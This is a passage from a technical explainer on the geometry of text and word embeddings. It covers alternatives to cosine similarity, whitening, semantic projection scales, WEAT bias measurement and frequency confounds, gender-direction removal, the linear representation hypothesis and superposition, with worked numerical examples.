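The first vector matches x on the large coordinate but has the others in reverse order. The second differs from x on the large coordinate and matches it on all the others. The cosine depends almost entirely on the large coordinate, while rank correlation is slightly higher for the second vector. With n coordinates, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers a perfect rank correlation to 1 − 6/(n + 1), which is still 0.992 in 768 dimensions.

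Manhattan distance is less sensitive than Euclidean distance to a large difference in one coordinate because it doesn't square the differences. A difference of 100 adds 100 to the sum instead of 10,000. Like standardising, both measures help only because the excess variance lies along one or a few of the model's own axes.

The share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted the gain from alternatives to cosine, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the encoders. In the extreme case, GPT-2, one coordinate held 41% of the variance and the best alternative scored 0.148 higher than cosine. To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed the ten leading components from each encoder. On the nine encoders with concentrated variance, this raised cosine's score and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10% of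 it, so merely reducing the number of dimensions doesn't explain the improvement. On the other encoders, removing the leading components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, which suggests that those components carried useful information.

A mean offset alone didn't make other measures better than cosine. In E5-large, random sentence pairs had an average cosine of 0.70, but the variance was well spread and no other measure helped noticeably. In Mistral-7B, the average was only 0.47, but the variance was concentrated. The average cosine is therefore a poor guide to whether to replace cosine with another measure.

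Neither remedy makes a plain language model perform as well as a good embedding model. Even with ten components removed, the plain language models averaged 0.417, well below the 0.602 that the embedding models reached without any correction.

### Training the cosine directly

Nine of the ten encoders in the second group went through contrastive training, which makes the cosine part of the loss. Each training batch contains pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. For a text xᵢ with partner yᵢ, a typical loss is

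L = −log [ exp(cos(xᵢ, yᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all the partners in the batch, and τ is a small constant such as 0.05. The loss is low when xᵢ has a much higher cosine with its own partner than with the others. Suppose the cosine is 0.9 with the right partner and 0.8 with each of 99 wrong ones. The fraction inside the logarithm is 0.07, so training lowers the cosines with the wrong partners. If they fall to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.97.

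SGNS and GloVe are trained on dot products, so their cosines are a by-product. Contrastive training instead adjusts the cosines that users later compute, but these still reflect whatever the training pairs had in common. For example, a model trained on questions and answers learns to place a question near its answer, even though the two differ in meaning.

The loss also discourages vectors from crowding in one direction, because their cosines would then be nearly equal. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) reports an IsoScore of 0.16 for a contrastively trained version of BERT-large. The original model scored 0.10 with averaged word vectors and 0.02 with the vector of its special first token.

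However, contrastive training doesn't guarantee evenly spread vectors. Adding the same amount to every cosine leaves the loss unchanged, and a small τ magnifies the remaining differences, so a mean offset like that of E5-large can survive. E5-Mistral, one of the contrastively trained encoders in Parupudi's study, still had concentrated variance, and other measures beat cosine on it. Multilingual BERT had no contrastive training, but its variance was well spread and the other measures didn't help. The spread of variance was therefore a better guide than the training method to whether another measure would help.

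### When uneven variance is useful

Spreading the variance of vectors more evenly across directions can harm a text classifier. A linear classifier, which scores each class by a dot product, trains best when the texts of each class are close together and far from those of other classes. If each of K classes shrank to a single point, the vectors would vary in at most K − 1 directions, so with two classes all the variance would lie along one line.

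Mickus and colleagues tested this by training sentence and word vectors directly on four classification tasks. IsoScore fell as the classes separated into clusters, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. Clusters and isotropy can coexist, although the paper claims they are incompatible. For example, three equal, tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle have the same variance in every direction of the plane. The conflict arises when there are far fewer classes than dimensions, which is the usual case. Mickus and colleagues suggest that isotropy helps in similarity tests because those tests depend on graded rankings, and clusters cause sudden jumps in the cosine.

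Some current embedding models use different amounts of the space for different tasks. Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts under different instructions using gte-Qwen2, a model that takes an instruction with each text. IsoScore was 0.078 with instructions for judging similarity and 0.005 with instructions for classification. With only 2 of its 3,584 coordinates, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 on classification tasks, slightly more than E5-large with all 1,024.

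Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, changed isotropy during training instead of afterwards. They took three models, including BERT, and trained each on nine language tasks with the loss

L = task loss + λ (1 − isotropy)

where isotropy is a version of IsoScore that works on small batches. A positive λ makes the vectors more even and a negative one makes them less even. Negative values worked best, and the resulting models beat ordinary training in 21 of 27 comparisons, although 18 of the 21 gains were smaller than one point. The researchers chose λ from six values for each task, which may account for some of these small gains. They also tried Gao and colleagues' penalty on the average cosine. It moved the mean of the vectors but left IsoScore below 0.01.

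These results concern models that process their own vectors through trained layers, and Rudman and Eickhoff limit their conclusion to this kind of further training. The results show that an embedding can have a low isotropy score without being bad, but they are not evidence that uneven vectors give better cosines.

Whitening a trained model's sentence vectors usually hurts classification, but its effect on similarity tests depends on the model. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) whitened sentence vectors from eight models and trained a classifier on each of seven datasets. Accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. On similarity tests, whitening helped plain BERT and LLaMA but not an OpenAI embedding model or most of the models trained for similarity.

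The largest losses have a simple explanation. LLaMA's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and one dataset contains only 3,777 sentences. When there are no more vectors than dimensions, whitening them within the space they span normally gives every pair the same cosine,

−1 / (n − 1)

where n is the number of vectors. All information about which sentences are alike disappears. LLaMA's accuracy on this dataset fell from 90.4% to 60.8%, while that of BERT, with 768 dimensions, fell only from 86.2% to 82.2%. Whitening therefore needs many more vectors than dimensions, like the 100,000 that Ono and colleagues used.

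LLaMA's accuracy also fell from 87.1% to 75.9% on a dataset with 10,664 sentences, so a shortage of vectors can't explain all the losses. When there are enough vectors, whitening is a linear transformation that a linear classifier could in principle undo. But the classifier learns from a limited number of examples, and after whitening the noisy directions vary as much as the informative ones. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) argues that this can reduce or even prevent generalisation. Milder corrections needn't have this effect. When Mu and Viswanath removed only the mean and two or three components from static embeddings, neural text classifiers did better in 34 of 40 comparisons and about equally well in the rest.

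## Can a direction measure an attribute such as size or gender?

A direction built from words with opposite meanings can rank things by some attributes much as people do. In GloVe, the direction from words for *small* to words for *large* ranks animals by size fairly well, but directions built similarly fail to rank animals by weight or cities by cost. Gender is among the attributes that directions measure best. But scores for gender or racial bias also depend on how common the words are, which words the researcher chose and how unevenly the embedding's variance is spread. So a high score alone doesn't show that a text contains a stereotype.

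### Building a scale from opposed words

To build a scale of size, subtract the vector of *small* from the vector of *large*. The difference a is an axis that points from small to large. The projection of a word x onto this axis is

x · a / ‖a‖

which is how far x extends in the axis's direction. The cosine of x and a also divides by the length of x, so it gives the share of x that lies along the axis.

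Suppose *large* is (3, 2) and *small* is (3, −1), so that the axis is (0, 3):

| | Vector | Projection onto *large* alone | Projection onto the axis | Cosine with the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whale | (6, 3) | 6.66 | 3 | 0.45 |
| elephant | (1, 2) | 1.94 | 2 | 0.89 |
| mouse | (4, −1) | 2.77 | −1 | −0.24 |

Projection onto *large* alone ranks the mouse above the elephant, because *mouse* has a large component in the direction that *large* and *small* share. Subtracting *small* from *large* cancels that shared component, and projection onto the resulting axis ranks the three animals correctly. Cosine similarity with the axis ranks the elephant above the whale, because *whale* has a long vector that points mostly in other directions.

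Neither projection nor cosine is always better. Projection depends on the length of the word's vector, which partly reflects the word's frequency, while cosine is sensitive to a mean offset. Subtracting the mean from every vector leaves the axis unchanged and shifts all the projections equally, so their order stays the same. Stretching the space can change how words rank on either measure.

Social scientists often build scales from reference words in this way. In *Word Embedding for Social Sciences*, Matsui and Ferrara (2022) found that most of the papers they surveyed used word vectors to define a variable that stood for a concept. They warn that common similarity measures can give different results even when they agree overall.

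### Comparing projections with human ratings

In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested such scales on nine categories, including animals, cities, professions and first names. Most categories had 50 members. They paired the categories with 17 attributes to get 52 combinations, such as animals by size and sports by danger. For each combination, 25 people rated every item on a sliding scale between the attribute's two extremes.

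They used three words for each end of a scale, such as *dangerous*, *deadly* and *threatening* at one end and *safe*, *harmless* and *calm* at the other. They then averaged the nine differences between vectors from opposite ends, which gives the same axis as subtracting the average of one group from the average of the other. The vectors came from a 300-dimensional GloVe model trained on 42 billion words.

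The median correlation between projections and ratings was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 correlations were above 0.5. For a typical combination, the projections put 65% of item pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50% expected by chance. When Grand and colleagues used only one end of each scale, the median correlation fell to 0.06, so the method depends on subtracting one end from the other. With other models, the median was 0.42 for BERT, 0.41 for fastText, 0.33 for word2vec and 0.26 for ELMo.

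The results varied greatly between attributes, and even between categories for the same attribute:

| Attribute | Higher correlations | Lower correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | names 0.94, professions 0.92 | animals 0.70 |
| Danger | weather 0.79, cities 0.71 | sports 0.38 |
| Size | mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67 | cities 0.14 |
| Intelligence | names 0.65, sports 0.61 | animals 0.08 |
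| Location (indoors or outdoors) | sports 0.65 | professions −0.13 |
| Cost | states 0.02 | clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |
| Weight | | animals 0.07 |

Disagreement between raters doesn't explain most of the failures. The average ratings from two halves of a group of raters typically correlated at 0.94, and the researchers had already dropped four combinations on which people hardly agreed.

Large animals are usually heavy, so an embedding that ranks animals by size contains much of the information needed to rank them by weight. The weight scale probably failed because its reference words didn't define the right direction. *Light* and *heavy*, for example, are also common in texts about lamps and music. A failed scale therefore doesn't show that the embedding lacks the information.

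A few extreme items account for part of the success. Among the 32 combinations with clearly significant results, the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47 when the researchers removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings. People also agreed slightly less about the remaining items.

### Do different word pairs give the same direction?

If size were a single direction, *large* minus *small* and *huge* minus *tiny* should point the same way. For each attribute, Grand and colleagues compared each of nine such differences with the average of the other eight and found a mean cosine of 0.53, or an angle of about 58 degrees. The mean cosine with differences for other attributes was 0.10.

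The figure of 0.53 overstates the agreement, because the nine differences share words. Even if all six reference words had perpendicular vectors of equal length, each difference would have a cosine of 0.43 with the average of the other eight. To see this, let the words be a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₁, b₂, b₃, and take the difference a₁ − b₁. The other eight differences add up to

2a₁ + 3a₂ + 3a₃ − 2b₁ − 3b₂ − 3b₃

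The dot product of this sum with a₁ − b₁ is 4, and the product of their lengths is √44 × √2, or about 9.38. A fairer test would compare only differences with no words in common. Averaging several word pairs makes the scale depend less on any one pair, but it doesn't show that the pairs all measure the same thing.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Measuring social bias is harder, because there is often no agreed set of correct scores. The standard method comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts a psychological test that infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words. It uses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words. The score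 of a single target word w is

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = [average of s over X − average of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

If all the vectors have length one, s is the dot product of w with the vector obtained by subtracting the average of B from the average of A. The WEAT is therefore closely related to projection onto an axis between two groups of words.

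*The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) describes a 2017 finding by Caliskan and colleagues that male names were closer to career words and female names to family words. When Ono and colleagues repeated this test with eight words in each set, the effect size was 1.72 in GloVe and 1.89 in word2vec. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used longer lists of attribute words and supported another of Caliskan and colleagues' findings, that European-American names are closer to pleasant words than African-American names are.

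The effect size measures how cleanly the two groups of scores separate, not how strong the association is. If two male names score 0.03 and 0.01, and two female names score −0.01 and −0.03, the effect size is 1.79. It would still be 1.79 if every score were ten times as large. With only one word in each target set, the standard deviation is half the gap between the two scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the gap. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

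The score also depends on which words are used. Two of the standard tests compare European-American and African-American names with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, but one uses 32 names per group and the other 16. Ono and colleagues found that BERT's effect size was 0.55 with the longer lists of names and 1.19 with the shorter ones. For a version of BERT with contrastive training, it was 0.50 with the longer lists and 0.21 with the shorter ones. Someone who saw these scores first could choose the lists that made a given model look more biased.

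To check that a result isn't due to chance, researchers repeatedly divide the target words into two random groups and count how often the difference between them is larger than the original one. With eight names in each group, there are 12,870 possible divisions. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) presents this permutation test as a safeguard against effect sizes that arise only from how vectors are distributed in the space. But the test doesn't change the words' vectors, so if all the names in one group are common and all those in the other are rare, a difference caused by frequency will still look significant.

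### Removing the gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) set out to measure stereotypes in an embedding and remove them. They used the Google News word2vec vectors, scaled to length one. On the axis from *he* to *she*, the occupations nearest the *she* end were *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist*, and those nearest the *he* end were *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege*. People recruited online agreed that the embedding's associations matched common stereotypes.

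Not every association with gender is a stereotype, since *brother* is male by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore separated words that specify a gender from words that should be neutral, such as *nurse*, and aimed to place each neutral word at equal distances from *he* and *she*. For vectors of length one, this means that the word's dot product with *she* − *he* must be zero. If g is the gender direction, with length one, subtracting a word's part along it achieves this:

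w′ = w − (w · g) g

They estimated the gender direction from several word pairs, such as *she* and *he* or *mother* and *father*, so that it depended less on any one pair.

They also described indirect bias, in which two gender-neutral words are close because they share a gender association. *Receptionist*, for example, was much closer to *softball* than to *football*. They estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the association between *receptionist* and *softball*, compared with −1% for *pitcher* and *softball*, which are related through the game itself. One of their aims was to reduce indirect bias, which is much harder than setting one dot product to zero.

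In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that words that had leaned female in the original embedding still clustered together after the removal, as did words that had leaned male. They also showed that a classifier could learn to tell the two groups apart.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate be the gender direction, and suppose the second reflects the topics that appear near each occupation:

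| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (3, 4) | (0, 4) |
| receptionist | (2, 4) | (0, 4) |
| captain | (−3, −4) | (0, −4) |
| architect | (−2, −4) | (0, −4) |

After removal, all four words score zero on the gender direction. But *nurse* and *receptionist* now have a cosine of 1 with each other and −1 with *captain* and *architect*, so the two groups are still completely separate. Although the second coordinate wasn't built from gendered words, it carries the same information across these occupations. The gender score can't reveal this, because removal sets it to zero for every word.

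A direction can measure a concept well without capturing everything the embedding encodes about it. Projections onto a gender axis correlated at 0.92 with people's ratings of professions, but removing such an axis leaves much of the gender information in place.

### Scores that follow word frequency

Word frequency affects cosines, so it also affects bias scores when the two sets of reference words differ in frequency, as they often do. In the English Wikipedia, *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times.

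In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023), Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues scored words by their average cosine with eight female words minus their average cosine with eight male words. In pretrained GloVe vectors, the 3,000 or so most frequent words leaned male and rarer words leaned female. In pretrained word2vec vectors, scores shifted strongly towards male among the 100 most frequent words.

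Valentini and colleagues tested whether common words lean male because they really appear in more male contexts. They averaged the scores from five versions of Wikipedia that had been shuffled, which removed any gender bias from the text. Frequent words still leaned male in both GloVe and SGNS, and the effect was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences.

They compared these scores with a simpler one based on PMI:

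log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

Here P(x | A) is the probability of finding x near one of the female words, and P(x | B) is the probability of finding it near one of the male words. If *nurse* makes up 2 in 10,000 of the words near female words and 1 in 10,000 of those near male words, its score is log 2, or 0.69. In shuffled text the two probabilities are equal apart from chance, so a word's frequency shouldn't affect its score. The scores stayed roughly constant across frequencies, with a slight lean towards male.

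Counting words that appear together can also mislead, because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that *male nurse* is several times as common as *female nurse*, so a count of direct co-occurrences could make *nurse* look more male than *quarterback*. In the embedding, *nurse* is closer to *female*, because its vector also reflects the other words that appear near it. Since both methods can distort, a result that holds with both is more convincing than one that holds with only one.

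In another experiment, Valentini and colleagues reduced the frequency of *he* while keeping its typical contexts the same. They randomly deleted sentences containing *he* until it occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while the frequency of *she* hardly changed. Then they retrained the embeddings and measured how much closer each of 4,384 words was to *she* than to *he*.

GloVe's scores changed most. Frequent words moved towards whichever pronoun was more common, and rare words moved towards the rarer one. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, while *lioness* scored as more male than *wrestler*. In fastText, all the words eventually leaned female. In SGNS, the effect appeared only in frequent words. The researchers found similar distortions when they compared *african* with *european* and *rich* with *poor*.

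These reversals required a much larger imbalance than in the original Wikipedia, where *he* is about three times as common as *she*. But names of ethnic groups, or words from different periods, can differ in frequency by far more than that. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing reference words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating random documents before training until the frequencies match. Balancing is difficult with long word lists because each added document also changes the frequencies of other words.

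### Whitening before the association test

Bias scores can also change when researchers correct the embedding for anisotropy. In August 2026, Ono and colleagues ran ten standard WEATs before and after whitening on seven models: GloVe, word2vec, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and contrastively trained versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Of the 70 combinations of test and model, 12 lost statistical significance after whitening and 10 gained it.

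| Association tested | Model | Effect size before | Effect size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant words | GPT-2 | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| The same | RoBERTa with contrastive training | 1.47 | 0.15 |
| European-American names with pleasant words, African-American names with unpleasant words | GloVe | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | word2vec | 1.89 | 1.81 |
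| Mathematics with male words, arts with female words | word2vec | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| The same | BERT with contrastive training | 0.47 | 1.18 |

Eight of the twelve associations that disappeared after whitening were in the tests of racial bias. Without whitening, several models would have seemed more biased on these tests, and associations in other tests would have been missed. Raw scores are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on bias.

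Some results changed significance after only a small shift. In the contrastively trained BERT, one race test crossed the threshold by falling from 0.50 to 0.32. But 29 of the 70 combinations either changed significance or shifted by more than 0.5, so the threshold alone can't explain the pattern.

The average cosine poorly predicted which models' results would change. RoBERTa had an average of 0.95 and one changed result, while word2vec had an average of 0.06 and three changed results. The formula for a mean offset helps explain why. If the deviations from the mean all have the same length and are at right angles to it, the offset turns every cosine c into α + βc, with the same α and β for all pairs. Subtracting the two averages in s removes α, and dividing by the standard deviation removes β. A simple mean offset therefore leaves the effect size unchanged, so any changes must come from variance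 concentration or unequal deviations.

It is less clear when whitened scores are better than raw ones. The case for whitening is strong for GPT-2, whose raw vectors linked weapons with pleasant words, contrary to a well-established human association. Whitening restored the link between weapons and unpleasant words and raised the model's correlation with WordSim-353 from 0.26 to 0.62. For word2vec, whitening lowered the correlation with WordSim-353 from 0.69 to 0.66 and raised the correlation with SimLex-999 from 0.44 to 0.47, so there is little reason from these tests to trust the whitened score for mathematics and arts over the raw one. In the contrastively trained RoBERTa, whitening nearly erased the link between weapons and unpleasant words. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting both sets of scores.

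### Do bias scores match outside data?

The main defence of these methods is that their scores agree with facts about society. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) describes a comparison between US labour statistics and how close occupation words are to female names. In 2018 Nikhil Garg and colleagues measured the gender associations of occupations in historical texts. According to Valentini and colleagues, these associations correlated with the percentage of women employed in each occupation over time.

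This is good evidence that embeddings capture real differences between occupations. If the scores reflected only word frequency, they would match employment figures only if word frequency did too. But a correlation supports only the ranking of occupations. Adding 0.1 to every score would leave the correlation unchanged but switch some occupations from leaning male to leaning female. So an embedding can correctly place *nurse* further towards the female end than *engineer* without showing where neutral lies.

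It is also unclear what the scores measure, even when they agree with employment figures. An embedding may associate *nurse* with women because most nurses are women, because writers hold a stereotype about nurses, or both.

A bias score can correlate with outside data for reasons other than bias. In 2022 Austin van Loon and colleagues applied the WEAT to social media posts from different US metropolitan areas. Anti-Black scores correlated strongly with several other measures of racial animus in the same areas, but the frequency of Black names relative to White names accounted for all of these correlations. Embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones, and Black names were rarer in posts from areas where fewer Black people lived. A correlation with outside data therefore supports a bias score only if it remains after controlling for word frequency.

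## Do angles between directions inside a language model show how concepts relate?

Angles between directions in a language model can show how concepts relate, but only after someone chooses an inner product, because the model's predictions don't determine one. Directions with a large cosine between them often represent related concepts. A cosine near zero is weak evidence that concepts are unrelated or independent, since most pairs of directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, lie along a curve rather than a single direction.

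### Three uses of a direction

Researchers took the idea that a relation such as male to female is a direction from word vectors and applied it to language models, where it became known as the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that people use this name for at least three claims:

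- **Output words:** the output vectors of *king* and *queen* differ in the same direction as those of *man* and *woman*.
- **Prediction:** a linear classifier, called a probe, can tell from a hidden state whether the next word will be French, for example.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector to the hidden state changes one concept in the output and leaves the others alone. Researchers call this steering.

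The three directions may differ. A probe learns whatever helps it predict, so if the French texts in its training data are mostly about men, its direction for French may partly reflect maleness.

The output-word direction and the steering direction can differ too. A model scores each word by the dot product of its output vector with the hidden state h, so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = (e_queen − e_king) · h

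Adding a vector v to h changes this log ratio by (e_queen − e_king) · v. For v to change sex but not language, its dot product must be positive with the male-to-female direction and zero with the English-to-French direction.

Suppose the output vectors are (0, 0) for *king*, (1, 0) for *queen*, (1, 1) for the French *roi* (king) and (2, 1) for *reine* (queen). The male-to-female direction is (1, 0) and the English-to-French direction is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the log ratio of *queen*'s probability to *king*'s by 1, but it also raises the log ratio of *roi* to *king* by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the *queen*-to-*king* log ratio by 1 and leaves the *roi*-to-*king* log ratio unchanged. The direction that changes sex without changing language is therefore 45 degrees away from the direction from *king* to *queen*.

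### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch call two concepts causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Sex and language are separable, as the four words show, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. The paper proposes measuring angles with a causal inner product, which is any inner product that makes separable concepts perpendicular.

Such a choice is possible because, as in SGNS, an invertible matrix can change the angles without changing the predictions, but parallel directions stay parallel. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds in either all or none of the models that make the same predictions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat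 as the same. If two representations count as the same whenever an invertible matrix maps one to the other, ordinary angles aren't a property of the representation.

To find a causal inner product, Park, Choe and Veitch assume that learning one concept of a randomly drawn vocabulary word tells us little about a separable one. For example, knowing that the word is French hardly helps us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leads to a family of inner products, from which they choose

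⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. This is the ordinary dot product after whitening. For the four words, Σ has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and Σ⁻¹ has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8).

| Directions | Ordinary cosine | Causal cosine |
|---|---|---|
| *king* to *queen*, and *king* to *roi* | 0.71 | 0 |
| *king* to *queen*, and *queen* to *roi* | 0 | −0.71 |

The first pair changes sex and language separately, so we want the causal right angle. In the second pair, going from *queen* to *roi* changes the language but also reverses the change of sex, which fits a negative cosine.

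The matrix Σ⁻¹ also converts output-word directions into steering directions. For example, it converts (1, 0) into (4, −4), which points the same way as (1, −1). Park, Choe and Veitch prove that every causal inner product connects the two kinds of direction in this way.

The choice of Σ⁻¹ is still partly a convention. In d dimensions, the theory leaves d numbers free, or 4,096 for the model tested. The paper acknowledges that it has no principle for setting them, and Σ⁻¹ is the most convenient option.

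### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Most were grammatical or semantic relations from an analogy test, such as *accept* to *accepted*. Four were pairs of languages, and one went from common words to rarer synonyms. They estimated each concept's direction from 4 to 63 word pairs by averaging the vector differences between the two words in each pair.

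For 26 of the 27 concepts, the difference between the two words in a pair matched the average difference in the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as *bus* and *seats*.

Under the causal inner product, the directions for most concepts were nearly perpendicular to each other. Those with larger inner products mostly represented related concepts, such as different changes to verbs or pairs of languages. Capitalisation also had larger inner products with every language pair except French and Spanish, perhaps because those two languages have similar rules for capital letters.

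The directions also worked for prediction and steering. The French-to-Spanish direction, estimated from single words, distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male-to-female direction didn't. Adding the male-to-female steering vector after "Long live the" made *queen* the most likely next word instead of *king*. Across 15 such prompts, it raised the odds of *queen* over *king* but hardly changed the odds of *King* over *king*.

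In LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product worked surprisingly well and also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular. It failed mainly on the common-to-rare direction, which had high cosines with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product didn't reflect meaning, but the causal one did. The paper suggests that Gemma's origin may be meaningful because the model uses the same vectors for input and output. But the origin's position can't affect these angles, because each direction is a difference between two vectors.

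### Categories within categories

Some concepts, such as *animal*, have no natural opposite to subtract, so *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives each category its own vector in the whitened space. Adding the vector for *animal* to a hidden state should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of different animal words. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with this vector, so *dog* and *cat* count equally as animals.

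The theory then predicts that the *animal* vector is perpendicular to the difference between *mammal* and *animal*. For example, let *animal* be (2, 0, 0), *mammal* (2, 1, 0) and *bird* (2, 0, 1). The difference between *mammal* and *animal* is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to *animal*. *Mammal* and *bird* have a cosine of 0.8 because both contain the *animal* vector.

To test this, Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories from WordNet and estimated a vector for each from Gemma-2B's output vectors. They then subtracted each category's vector from the vector of a subcategory. The cosine between this difference and the category's vector was close to zero, as predicted, but not when they used the ordinary dot product. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

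They also added the plant-to-animal direction to hidden states. This raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average. The log odds between mammal and reptile words changed by only −0.06 on average, but individual word pairs changed more, with a standard deviation of 1.22, enough to multiply or divide the odds by 3.4.

### Right angles from random words

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that these right angles appear almost everywhere after whitening. They repeated the analysis with emotions, with categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, and with random, untrained output vectors, and got plots much like those for animals. They conclude that the results follow trivially from whitening and high dimension.

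Whitening forces most cosines to be small. If whitened word vectors in n dimensions all have the same length, their average squared cosine is 1/n, counting each vector's cosine with itself, which is the same as for random directions. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, a typical cosine between two words is therefore about 0.02, whatever the words mean. Any information about meaning must lie in which pairs differ from that level.

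A made-up hierarchy can also produce the predicted right angle. Suppose a, b and c are perpendicular unit vectors for three unrelated words. All three words belong to an invented category, *blegg*, and only the first belongs to a subcategory. If a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, *blegg* is (a + b + c)/3 and the subcategory is a. The dot products of *blegg* with a and with itself are both 1/3, so *blegg* is perpendicular to the difference between the two categories, a − *blegg*.

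One of the hierarchy paper's authors replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier post about the same experiments. The post's plot of sadness and joy hadn't used an estimated vector for joy. When this author estimated vectors for both emotions, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the typical chance value, so the vectors were neither perpendicular nor opposite.

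Park and colleagues also added controls in which they replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosines were far from zero. High dimension alone would predict this, because unrelated vectors in high dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular. If a parent and child are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the child minus the parent is −0.71. High dimension therefore doesn't explain the near-zero values for true parents, which could come from either meaning or the *blegg* effect.

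A second control distinguished between these two explanations. Park and colleagues shuffled the output vectors among the words, and the right angles remained, as expected from the *blegg* effect. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a subcategory's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The cosines stayed near zero with the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 with the shuffled ones.

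This is good evidence that the right angles in WordNet's hierarchy partly reflect meaning, but not that every right angle in a whitened space does. Golechha accepted that the new controls were much better but remained concerned about steering, because adding the vector for sadness won't necessarily reduce joy if the two aren't opposites. The hierarchy paper argues that they needn't be opposites, because some contexts should make both *sad* and *joy* more likely.

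Later studies still use the causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats near-zero values between language directions as a sign that the languages are approximately separable. This conclusion needs a comparison with chance, because values are typically small after whitening. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether whitening improves the alignment of concept directions between languages. In 17 models and four language pairs, it found no added benefit by its measure.

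*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry of hierarchies to which words occur together, much as earlier work did for word analogies.

### More concepts than dimensions

The directions for two unrelated concepts can have a nonzero cosine because a model has too few dimensions to make all its concept directions perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, models store many more concepts than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. This works if only a few concepts are active at once.

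For example, three unrelated concepts fit most evenly into a plane when their directions are 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a cosine of −0.5. If only the first concept is active, with strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative values with zero gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are both active with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active concept appears half as strong as it is. This unwanted overlap is called interference.

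With k directions in n dimensions, where k is larger than n, the root-mean-square cosine between different directions can't be lower than

√[(k − n) / (n(k − 1))]

For 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, this overlap is 0.015, about the same as for random directions. A single overlap this small is harmless, but 100 active concepts of strength 1 would typically add interference of about 0.15 when the model reads another concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of concepts a model can store this way grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

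A cosine of 0.01 or 0.02 between two concepts' directions may therefore be only interference. A larger cosine doesn't necessarily reflect similar meanings either. Interference matters only when both concepts are active, so training puts little pressure on the model to separate two concepts that never occur together.

### Comparing features from sparse autoencoders

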